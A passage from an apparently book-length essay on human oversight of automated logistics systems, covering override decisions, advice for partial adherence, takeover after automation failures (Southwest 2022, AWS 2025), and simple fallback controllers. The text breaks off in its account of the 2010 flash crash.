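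If staff override the software because it lacks information, different people should make the same change in the same kind of case and be able to name the missing fact. The company can then add that fact to the data, and if the overrides stop, the diagnosis was probably right. If staff override it because they distrust it, overrides should jump after a visible mistake, even in unrelated cases, and should vary widely between people who do similar work. Staff also override instructions to make the job easier, as with many of the switches to larger boxes, and these overrides should become more common as the instructions get more complicated.

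The size of a change may also help people decide whether to override the system. In 2009, Robert Fildes and colleagues examined demand forecasts from four supply-chain companies. According to *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), they found that small human adjustments tended to make forecasts less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them. Perhaps people make large changes only when they have a definite reason, and small ones because they want some influence over the result.

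The log should also record whether each override worked. Suppose a correct override gains 2 and a wrong one loses 8, so staff must be right more than 80 per cent of the time for overrides to produce a net gain. Out of 100 overrides, 60 were right, and the 100 together lost 40 × 8 − 60 × 2 = 200. But 20 of them were for new products, and 18 of those were right, for a gain of 18 × 2 − 2 × 8 = 20. The other 80 lost 220. This suggests allowing overrides only for new products, though 20 cases are too few to be sure. Staff who were right only 75 per cent of the time, too rarely to break even, would still get at least 18 out of 20 right about one time in eleven.

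A log of overrides doesn't usually show what would have happened without them. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan have studied a related problem in theory, for decisions such as whether to take a biopsy, where people learn the truth only if they act. As Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report it, the study concluded that even a rational person may never learn how good the machine is, and may go on overruling it indefinitely. To avoid this, a company can follow the software in a random sample of the cases that staff want to override, as long as a mistake would do little harm. According to an Amazon document quoted by El HuffPost, nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy unless it is in control. That is a good reason to give it control of a random sample, as the car-parts retailer did, but not to enforce every recommendation.

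At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, algorithms set most prices, and managers can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there to measure how these overrides affect the business. This kind of test is therefore possible even in a company that makes a very large number of decisions.

Once a log shows where people do better than the system, they can set limits in advance instead of reviewing each decision. This is especially useful when a plan expires within minutes. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse a petrol station whose software recommends 5.10 dollars a gallon while a nearby rival charges 4.80. The manager caps the price at 5.00 and otherwise follows the software. Chen, Hu and Li show mathematically that a fixed cap usually brings no benefit if the algorithm keeps getting closer to the best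 price with more data. A cap can help if the algorithm lacks information about competitors, uses the wrong model of demand or learns from faulty data. More data may not fix these problems, so a manager who suspects one of them has a reason to keep the cap.

### Advice for people who will follow only some of it

Most optimisers choose the plan that would be best if people followed it completely. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this plan can be bad advice if people follow only part of it. In their model, a person has a usual way of making each of a series of decisions. They follow the software's advice with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise do what they usually do. The software chooses the advice that gives the best result for that mixture.

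Suppose a depot normally keeps a spare van overnight and uses its usual route in the morning, at a total cost of 100. The software finds that lending the van to another depot and using a shorter route would cost only 80. But if the depot lends the van and then uses its usual route, it has to hire another at short notice, and the total is 180. Keeping the van and using the shorter route costs 90. If the manager follows each piece of advice with probability θ, independently, the expected costs are

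lend the van, shorter route: 100 + 70θ − 90θ²

keep the van, shorter route: 100 − 10θ.

With full adherence, the first piece of advice, to lend the van, is better because it costs 80 and the second costs 90. At θ = 0.8, the first costs 98.4 on average and the second costs 92. At θ = 0.7, the first costs an average of 104.9, so the depot would have been better off without any advice. The first is better than the second only if θ is above 8/9, or about 89 per cent.

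Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare departures from the advice can make the results arbitrarily worse than both the software's plan and the old routine. They also show how to convert the search for the best advice into a standard problem that existing methods solve efficiently. The best advice changes only at certain values of θ, such as 8/9 here, so a company may not need to know θ precisely.

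The basic model leaves out people's reasons for departing from the advice, which makes it easier to use, but those reasons can be important. Advice designed around random departures would undervalue a manager's decision to keep the van because a driver has just reported a breakdown. The paper tests the model on numerical examples. A depot would also have to estimate the adherence level, which might change when the advice changes.

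McLaughlin and Spiess focus more on what people know. Their software can recommend either choice or make no recommendation, and it should be designed to change decisions that people would otherwise get wrong. In an online experiment, participants each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. The most successful algorithm was built on the assumption that people would follow advice only when they were unsure. People who used it did better than both people without help and any of the algorithms alone. Software for dispatchers would therefore concentrate its advice on the routes where it is most likely to correct a mistake, and perhaps give none on routes the dispatcher already handles well.

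### Optimisers, language models and people

Baek and colleagues compared these ways of sharing decisions in a study of stock control, published in February 2026. The task was to decide how much of one product to order in each period, when demand could change suddenly and deliveries could arrive late or never. Their simple optimiser estimated average demand and how much demand varied, then chose a target stock level based on the profit from a sale, p, and the cost of holding an unsold item, h. It used the ratio p/(p + h) to set how strongly to guard against running out, much as a dispatcher can use l/(g + l) to decide how cautious to be about overriding.

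The researchers first tested the software without people, on 1,320 problems, 600 of which used real data. With Gemini 3 Flash as the language model, the optimiser alone scored 0.445 on a normalised measure of profit, and the language model alone scored 0.494. The best result, 0.538, came from giving the optimiser's recommendation to the language model and letting it make the final decision. The language model was better at detecting changes in demand and lost deliveries, and it applied general knowledge, such as the fact that swimwear is seasonal. The optimiser calculated more precisely and was less likely to treat random variation as a trend.

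In a preregistered classroom experiment, 69 participants then each played three games based on real data:

| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Optimiser alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the optimiser | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the optimiser | 0.482 |
| Person, shown the language model's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

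People who made the final decision improved on both kinds of software. They helped particularly when the language model failed to notice a lost delivery, which is the kind of missing information that justifies an override. Baek and colleagues compared the scores of different groups and estimate that at least 30 to 60 per cent of people, depending on the game, did better with the software than either would have done alone. Occasional guidance didn't help in the same way, and it scored slightly lower on average than the language model alone.

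This is an unusually good result for people working with software. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles in which people and software together did best in only 16, and a meta-analysis in which they did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The experiment had only three games, and its simple optimiser left plenty of room for improvement. It also used a small, fast language model, and people might add less to a stronger one. Participants had time to read the reasoning before each order, unlike an operator with hundreds of decisions to make.

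### When one change disturbs many others

The override rule assumes that the gain and loss come from the decision itself. But a supervisor who moves order 412 to another workstation also disrupts other orders. Let k be the cost of this disruption, which arises whether or not the supervisor is right about order 412. The override then pays only when

p > (l + k)/(g + l).

With g = 8 and l = 2, the threshold rises from 20 to 50 per cent if the harm from disruption, k, is 3, and to 80 per cent if k is 6. If k is 8 or more, the override can't produce a net gain even if the supervisor is certain to be right about the order.

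Overriding the software can also prevent disruption. El HuffPost reports that one manager in the Amazon dispute said the software's staffing decisions sent some packages around the warehouse several times before anyone processed them properly. If that is right, k would be negative in that case. Local staff may see knock-on effects that the software's model leaves out, though they are less likely to see effects at the far end of the building.

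A supervisor can roughly estimate k by having the software recalculate the plan with the override and counting how many other decisions change. But robots already on their way can't follow a completely new plan, so the software should treat whatever has already happened as fixed when it recalculates. The estimate leaves out anything missing from the model, including the time staff need to adapt.

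None of the experiments above measures these effects for a closely linked plan. Baek and colleagues studied one product at a time because they reasoned that companies generally don't need to optimise the stock of different items together. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that each decision affects only its own outcome. Kesavan and Kushwaha repeated their analysis in a way meant to avoid products that complement one another, and got similar results. That is reassuring for car parts, but products on a shop shelf affect one another much less than robots at an intersection do.

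Ordinary experiments can give the wrong answer about whether overrides help. Suppose a warehouse allows overrides for a random half of its orders. Each override saves its own order 2 minutes but delays ten others by 30 seconds each, for a net loss of 3 minutes. If the delays fall equally on both halves, they cancel out in the comparison, and overrides appear to save time. A better test would be to allow overrides on randomly chosen days, forbid them on the rest, and compare total output. This captures most of the knock-on effects, although work left over from one day can still affect the next. It also takes longer, because each day counts as only one observation.

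In *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) study how to run experiments when many products share limited capacity. They note that companies still rarely use randomised experiments in managing stock. Designs like theirs could be adapted to test overrides by randomising whether they are allowed and measuring how the whole operation performs.

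## Watching the system and taking over when it fails

An override still leaves most decisions to the software, and people's job is mostly to watch. But if the software stops working, or its plans no longer fit what is happening, people have to make all the decisions themselves, often at short notice and on the busiest day of the year.

### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people struggle both to monitor an automated system and to take over when it fails. The paper is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where computers were replacing manual control. Designers who see operators as slow and unreliable try to remove them from the process. But designers can automate only what they know how to automate, so operators are left with the rest, including faults that nobody foresaw. The computers also take over the routine work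 through which operators used to learn how the plant behaves, so operators get less practice for the difficult cases they still have to handle.

An experienced operator can raise the temperature of a tank smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, then corrects too far the other way. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. If the temperature then swings up and down, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they are controlling it badly. They have probably taken over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

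Operators' knowledge also fades because, according to Bainbridge, people recall best what they use often. She wrote that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and that classroom teaching can't replace this. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never get the same experience. An airline could have this problem if the last schedulers who repaired its crew plans by hand have retired.

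People who take over also need to know what is happening at that moment. Manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Somebody who has to take over a warehouse immediately doesn't have that time, and may not know which orders are half picked or which pods are moving.

People are bad at watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on such a display for more than about half an hour. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice if the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a tank has a slow leak, a controller may open the inlet valve a little further each hour, and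 the level will look normal until the valve can't open any more.

The computer may also use more information than a person can, and make decisions faster than a person can check them. Bainbridge concluded that a person can't confirm in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But the company may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for those decisions, so she called the monitor's task "impossible". A separate checking program can do part of this job, but people still have to notice when that program stops working or its constraints no longer describe the situation.

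Her paper is mostly an argument, supported by other people's experiments and a few observations. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, since operators who keep their skills know they can cope if they have to take over.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. Nobody could run several thousand warehouse robots by hand, but a scheduler could reassign a few crews a day without the software. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most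 spending on training, because operators so rarely need to step in.

### What experiments have found

Researchers have since tested whether people cope worse with a failure when the automation was doing more of the work. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply to critics by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them published in 2014. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. In the meta-analysis, when the automation worked, people with more of it did better and tended to have less work. When it failed, they did worse and had less situation awareness (knowledge of what was going on).

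Nine of the experiments measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down. The average rank correlation between the degree of automation and their performance was −0.34, where 0 means no consistent relationship and −1 means performance fell with every step up in automation. The correlation with routine performance was +0.51. Performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer most when software went from analysing information to choosing what to do, though at most six of the experiments could support that comparison.

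These correlations don't show how much worse people did. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked conditions by whether the differences between them were statistically significant. Jamieson and Skraaning have questioned whether this method can support conclusions about performance, workload or awareness. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts.

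Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, give a clearer idea of the size of the effect in one task. They asked 204 students to control simulated air traffic. In three half-hour sessions, each student faced 30 pairs of aircraft that would come too close unless one changed altitude. For half of the students, the software made the change. For the others, it highlighted every pair on converging paths at the same altitude, including some that would pass safely, and the student decided which needed action. Both versions missed the same six conflicts.

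Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots, a speed used in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, and the minimum horizontal separation was 5 nautical miles. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of these conflicts they resolved. Students who had to decide for themselves raised more false alarms.

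Workload affected both groups. For each point that a student's workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. This matters for real takeovers because a failure usually increases the workload. The findings on trust are harder to interpret. Students whose trust in the software had risen above their usual level were more likely to resolve the conflicts it missed, but an earlier experiment by the same group found that rising trust slowed people down. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may help when it reflects a better sense of what the software will do.

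The software failed in one case out of five, which gave students a good reason to keep watching. People may pay far less attention to a system that fails once a year. The experiment also lasted only a few hours, so it could show the effects of inattention, but not of losing a skill over several years.

Experienced crews may cope better. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. The crews followed test procedures with varying amounts of software help. Their situation awareness increased with more automation, and the researchers did not find the expected harm to performance after a failure. They concluded that designers of complex systems should be cautious about relying on results from simple tasks.

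Wickens and colleagues objected that the simulated fault was a plant valve that failed to close, while the software guiding the crews kept working. Good software might well help people deal with a broken valve, but that is little evidence of what they would do if the software broke. They also pointed out that each condition had only eight crews, and that the awareness test covered which measurements were important, not their current values. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

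Their first objection seems right to me, and it matters for anyone who buys this kind of software. Even if a supplier truthfully shows that its product helps staff handle a blocked conveyor or a closed runway, the buyer still will not know how staff would manage without it.

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 chemical engineering students ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, some of them with an AI system that recommended actions. Those with the system reacted faster, recovered the plant sooner and followed the correct procedure more accurately, but the final consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. Eye tracking showed that the students with the system looked more at its suggestions and less at the written procedures.

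According to the paper's abstract, the system increased situational awareness, but in the detailed results awareness was lower in the group with AI. Abbas and colleagues warn of over-reliance. They treated the AI's suggestions as optimal, so the experiment couldn't show how the students would have responded to a bad one.

### When manual work can't keep up

In all these experiments, people had a task they could finish by hand. In logistics, even fully alert experts may have more work than they can do. The numbers in the following example are invented.

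During a storm, an airline has to reassign 300 crews an hour, and each reassignment takes a scheduler ten minutes. One scheduler can do six an hour, so the airline needs 50. It has 20, which is plenty on a normal day, when software does most of the work. The 20 schedulers complete 120 reassignments an hour, so the backlog grows by 180 an hour.

After four hours, 720 crews are waiting, and a crew that joins the queue will wait six hours. In general, if λ requests arrive each hour and staff complete μ, somebody who joins the queue after t hours has to wait

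(λ − μ)t/μ

hours, which in this case is 1.5t.

The delay makes the work less useful. Suppose a reassignment is usable for only two hours after a crew asks for it, because after that the crew has run out of legal working time or the flight has changed. The wait passes two hours only an hour and twenty minutes into the storm. If schedulers take requests in order, every crew that joins the queue after that will get a new assignment too late to use it.

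Many of those crews will then need another assignment. If half of the 120 reassignments completed each hour have to be redone, the backlog grows by 240 an hour instead of 180. After the storm, if new requests fall to 90 an hour and none of the work goes stale, the 20 schedulers reduce the backlog by 30 an hour and need a full day to clear 720 requests. If half of their work still goes stale, they make only 60 lasting reassignments an hour, and the backlog keeps growing.

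The airline could bring in more schedulers, but it would need 30 who already know the job. It could give the existing ones better tools, and if each reassignment took four minutes, 20 people could just keep up. The schedulers could also give priority to crews who still have time to use a new assignment, and accept that others will get no help. Or the airline could cancel flights early, which reduces the number of crews it needs, provided the cancellations don't leave other crews in the wrong cities. Automatic pauses and simpler fallback modes can also reduce the work before people have to take over.

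### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

In late December 2022, Southwest Airlines cancelled about 16,700 flights and stranded about two million passengers. *Written Testimony of Captain Casey Murray* (Murray, 2023) gives a day-by-day account, prepared for a US Senate committee. Murray was president of the union that represents Southwest's pilots and negotiates their contracts, so he had an interest in showing that managers, not pilots, were at fault.

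Southwest used separate programs for aircraft and crews. When flights were late or cancelled, a program that staff called the Baker optimised the rerouting of aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews. Another program, SkySolver, assigned pilots and flight attendants independently of each other. Its assignments could conflict with the Baker's plan. For example, the Baker might schedule an aircraft to leave Denver at noon when the only available pilots were in Chicago.

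On Tuesday 20 December, managers knew a winter storm was coming. They expected some cancellations in Denver and a possible closure of Chicago's Midway airport, and believed they had enough time to deal with both. They did not put extra schedulers on reserve. On Wednesday night, heavy snow and whiteout conditions in Denver delayed flights, and crews missed connections or reached the limits on their working day.

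On Thursday, Southwest began cancelling many more flights shortly before departure. Schedulers had already planned Friday around the delays and had to start again. On Friday, the Baker produced a recovery plan that failed because it didn't match the available crews.

By the weekend, schedulers were so overwhelmed that they told dispatchers they couldn't take any more questions. The scheduling systems had assigned some crew members wrongly and lost track of others, so staff had to trace people by hand. Crews who called to report where they were spent hours on hold, and their calls made the queue longer. The system for booking crews' hotels couldn't handle so many late changes either, which left many crews with nowhere to sleep and led to more reassignments.

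On Monday 26 December, Southwest cut its schedule by more than half until the end of Thursday. This should have reduced reassignments, but Murray says it also created new ones. The airline cancelled flights it considered to have no crew without making dispatchers check, but very few of them actually lacked an assigned captain and first officer. Each cancellation also disrupted the later flights of crews due to work on the same aircraft. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers, and Southwest flew 517 empty aircraft to get planes and crews back into position. Schedulers couldn't put some of the pilots travelling as passengers in charge of the flight they were on, which would have saved some flights.

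That night, the chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, acknowledged that schedulers were matching crews to flights by hand. He said aircraft were available but the airline's technology couldn't handle the matching.

The airline's chief executive, Bob Jordan, later rejected the idea that technology caused the collapse. He told Axios that bad weather had disrupted the network of crews and aircraft, which then overwhelmed the software until it was solving problems that were "already in the past". The schedulers in the invented example fall behind in the same way, but at Southwest the software fell behind first and then people did too. A few weeks before the storm, Jordan had told reporters that the airline had grown faster than its tools. During the crisis, another executive blamed pilots for calling in sick, reporting fatigue and not taking enough overtime.

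The union blamed poor preparation, outdated crew processes and software, and above all managers who had ignored years of warnings. Murray argued that the large number of pilots travelling as passengers proved that Southwest had enough pilots. He also pointed to October 2021, when thunderstorms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations and similar trouble with crews. All the airline's statements above come from his testimony, and he chose them to support the union's case. Even so, Watterson in his message and Jordan in his interview agreed with the union that the software couldn't keep up. They disagreed with it about whether this was a cause of the collapse or a result of it.

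The usual explanation for Southwest's failure is outdated tools rather than excessive optimisation. Murray acknowledges that people had said much about the airline's technology, but he thought this explanation missed the deeper failure of management. He also says that other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble, so how Southwest combined its programs and ran its scheduling must have mattered as well as the product.

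If anything, Southwest optimised too little of the problem at once, because it planned aircraft and crews separately. On a quiet day, the two may be what Simon called nearly decomposable, meaning that each can be planned almost independently, because most crews are where they are scheduled to be. In a storm, almost every change to an aircraft's route affects a crew. Software that plans both together, like Lufthansa's, should avoid conflicts between the two plans, though staff would find it harder to take over by hand if it failed.

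### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Three years later, an automated system failed at a company with very modern tools. On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers lost access to DynamoDB, a database service, in the northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, so they failed too. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains the cause in some detail.

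Computers find an online service through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates the service's name into numerical addresses. Services like DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and AWS has to keep changing them as machines fail or new ones become available. People couldn't do this by hand, so a program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan for which machines should receive traffic and in what proportions. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in separate locations so that if one fails, the others can carry on.

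Two of these copies caused the failure together. The plan numbers in this account are invented, but the steps are those that AWS describes:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts to update the records one by one. Unusual delays hold it up.
2. The Planner keeps producing newer plans. Enactor B picks up plan 140 and quickly applies it to every record.
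3. Enactor B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 140. At about the same time, Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main record for the region and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
4. The clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old, although the main record is now using it. This removes every address from the record.

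Customers' computers then looked up DynamoDB and found an empty entry. The automation couldn't repair it, because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying a new one. Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. Testing each Enactor alone would not have revealed the fault. Having several copies protected the service if one broke down, but it also made this fault possible.

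The record went blank at 11:48 pm Pacific time. By 12:38 am, engineers had traced the problem to DNS. By 1:15 am, they had used temporary measures to reconnect some internal services and repair tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored all the DNS information by 2:25 am, and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded old copies of the record.

That took a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption continued for almost another twelve. AWS also rents out virtual computers through a service called EC2. EC2's control software has to renew a lease on each physical server every few minutes, and the renewal depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unavailable, leases gradually expired. Virtual computers that were already running kept working, but customers couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease.

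When DynamoDB came back, the control software tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before finishing, and the software put them back in the queue. It made no progress despite working constantly, much like the schedulers whose reassignments went stale. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers moved carefully to avoid making it worse. At 4:14 am, after trying several remedies, they began limiting incoming requests and restarting selected control machines, which emptied the queues. All the servers had leases again by 5:28 am.

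The next backlog was in the software that gives new virtual computers their network settings. Until 10:36 am, some of the computers that customers started couldn't connect to anything. Another automated system, which tests whether the equipment that spreads traffic between computers is healthy, tested new machines before their network settings arrived, so it kept removing equipment from service and putting it back. The testing system then became overloaded, which triggered an automatic safeguard that took still more working capacity out of service. Engineers turned off the safeguard at 9:36 am, and the healthy equipment returned. EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 pm, and AWS gives 2:20 pm as the end of the event, although engineers were still restoring some customers' data-analysis systems early the next morning.

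This is AWS's own account, and the company has a commercial reason to describe the original fault as an unlikely interaction. But AWS also disclosed awkward details, such as the missing recovery procedure and a separate fault that stopped customers from opening support cases. Afterwards, it switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

### What stood in people's way

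People at Southwest and AWS had some of the same difficulties. The main obstacles at Southwest were workload and missing information, while the main obstacles at AWS changed as the recovery went on.

| Obstacle | Southwest | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Schedulers knew how to match a crew to a flight | Engineers took 50 minutes to trace the first fault and had no procedure for the lease backlog |
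| Speed | Crews' circumstances changed before new assignments were ready | The failure took effect at once, before anyone could step in |
| Workload | There were too many crews to reassign by hand | Automated systems had more work than they could finish |
| Missing information | Schedulers didn't know where some crews were | Engineers had to repair some of their own tools first |

Southwest's schedulers needed an accurate list of where crews were and a quicker way to assign them. A clearer explanation of the Baker's plan would have done little to help. More schedulers would have helped, but each would still have had to find crews by telephone. At AWS, engineers succeeded because a few actions, such as limiting requests and restarting machines, affected thousands of servers at once. They had to understand the system well enough to choose those actions. Even with more people, they could not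 have renewed a whole region's leases by hand. Southwest's managers also took a broad measure when they cut the schedule, but they did so without knowing which flights had crews.

Neither account shows that anybody had lost a skill, so these cases don't test Bainbridge's best-known claim. They fit other parts of her argument better. AWS's engineers had to deal with a situation nobody had planned for. They also lost some of their tools, and Bainbridge had warned that operators who rely on computer displays may lose them in an emergency.

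AWS responded partly by building tests of EC2's lease recovery at scale. Murray asked for full-scale simulations at Southwest, with front-line staff taking part. A smaller company could begin by switching off the crew software in an exercise, giving schedulers only the information they would still have in a real failure, and timing a few dozen reassignments. Multiplying the average time by the number of reassignments on its worst recent day would show roughly how many hours of work a takeover would require.

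## Designing systems that people can still stop and steer

Southwest's schedulers took over when crews were already scattered and the backlog was growing. Designers can make a takeover easier, and sometimes unnecessary, by deciding in advance what happens when the software goes wrong. They can keep a simpler controller ready, build in automatic pauses, leave spare capacity between parts of the system, and have people practise taking over. All of these measures use resources even when nothing fails.

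### A simple controller behind a complex one

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha argued that engineers can safely use a program they can't verify if a simple, verified program is ready to take its place. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) illustrated this with a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that is provably correct. A small verified program lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks the order in a single pass. If the fast program makes a mistake or runs out of time, bubble sort sorts the items instead, so the result is correct whatever is wrong with the fast program.

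Similarly, if a warehouse optimiser's plan failed a constraint check or arrived late, the software could pick orders by due time until the next plan was ready.

Physical systems are harder to guard because engineers often can't tell whether a command is correct before carrying it out. Sha's Simplex architecture handles this with a monitor that predicts the state a command would put the system in. The monitor rejects the command if a simple backup controller might be unable to recover from that state, and otherwise allows it, even if it may not be correct.

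The monitor must therefore switch controllers well before the system reaches a dangerous limit. In slides also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo compares waiting for the limit to braking just before a car hits a wall. For example, a server room might have to stay at or below 27°C. The simple controller runs every chiller at full power, but the chillers take five minutes to have any effect, and the room can warm by 0.4°C a minute until they do. If the monitor checks every five minutes, ten minutes may pass between the last acceptable reading and the first effect of the chillers. The room could warm by 4°C in that time, so the monitor must switch at 23°C. If it checked every minute, it could switch at 24.6°C.

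When the system's state x includes many measurements, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a function V(x) that keeps falling while the simple controller is in charge, until the system settles at its target. If every state with V(x) ≤ c is within the safety limits, those states form a recovery region, and the simple controller can keep the system safe from any state in it. The monitor lets the complex controller continue only while the next state will be inside this region.

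Engineers might instead write several complex programs and use the majority result. Foo's slides show why Sha preferred a simple backup. In Sha's model, a program of complexity C, developed with effort E, works without failure with probability e^(−C/E). With C = 1 and E = 10, that is 90.5 per cent. If three teams split the same effort equally and each write a version, each version works 74.1 per cent of the time, and at least two work only 83.3 per cent of the time, even on the optimistic assumption that their mistakes are unrelated. If half the effort goes into one complex program and half into a backup a tenth as complex, they work 81.9 and 98.0 per cent of the time, so both fail only about 0.4 per cent of the time. This assumes a monitor that always detects when the complex program has failed, so much of the difficulty lies in building that monitor.

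The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used rules developed for the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years by 2008. Sha wrote that under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Researchers now use the same design to guard neural networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as separating capability from authority, because the network can propose any action but acts only while the monitor allows it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a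 recovery region fixed in advance needs little computing but tends to be too cautious, while calculating one during operation allows more freedom but may need too much computing for a small device.

The guard can also fail. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, points out that an early prototype, which balanced a rod on a moving cart, could not have coped with a faulty sensor. A server-room monitor that reads 22°C when the room is at 28°C will never switch to the backup controller. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how the equipment behaves, so the simple backup controller may not work on the damaged system. The backup controller must also act in time, but Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, say that existing methods for designing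 backup controllers do not set a deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

Some logistics systems may have no adequate simple controller. A warehouse can pick orders by due date, but no short rule will put an airline's crews back in place after a storm. The airline has to keep disruptions small enough for its schedulers to handle. The disruptions they can handle form a kind of recovery region, but nobody can prove where its boundary is.

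### Google's cooling system

Google has cooled its data centres with a learned system that has a simpler fallback. In 2016 the company began using neural networks to recommend cooling settings, which staff then applied. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, report that staff found this took too much effort and asked whether the system could make similar savings without them. Google then let the system control the cooling directly.

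Every five minutes, the networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different actions would affect energy use. The software discarded low-confidence actions and chose those predicted to use the least energy within safety constraints that the operators had written. A separate control system at the data centre checked the chosen actions against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, which would return the cooling to ordinary on-site rules.

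Those rules serve the same purpose as Sha's simple controller. They had the advantage of being familiar, but Google's announcement includes no proof that they could recover from every state the AI was allowed to reach. Google also deliberately limited the AI to a narrower operating range, giving up some savings for safety. Even so, the system's efficiency gain over its past performance grew from 12 to about 30 per cent in nine months.

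The more famous figure, a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy, comes from the 2016 recommendation system. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted it for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The paper contrasts it with a well-documented 17.9 per cent cut in costs at Google's data centres in 2018, which used model predictive control, repeatedly planning a short way ahead. According to Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), the 40 per cent figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark, but reported savings may be a poor guide to what another operator could achieve.

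It is harder to tell how the system works today. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it in the present tense, which is weak evidence. Google reports that in 2025 overheads such as cooling used, on average, 9 per cent as much energy as computing did in its data centres. This average doesn't show how much of the cooling AI controls. The most useful record for oversight would show how often operators switch the AI off and what happens when they do.

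In 2024 ARIA, a British government research agency, proposed a way to get much stronger guarantees through its Safeguarded AI programme. An AI system would produce a controller, along with evidence that the controller meets a written safety specification in a mathematical model of its surroundings. A verifier would check the evidence before anyone used the controller, much as a simple program checks an optimiser's certificate. Electricity grids were among the possible uses. The guarantee is only as good as the model, so a grid operator would still need a fallback for when the grid doesn't behave as the model predicts.

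### A five-second pause

A system can also stop itself when a measurement passes a set limit, without anyone having to understand the cause first. This happened on a futures exchange during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission described in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

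That afternoon, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

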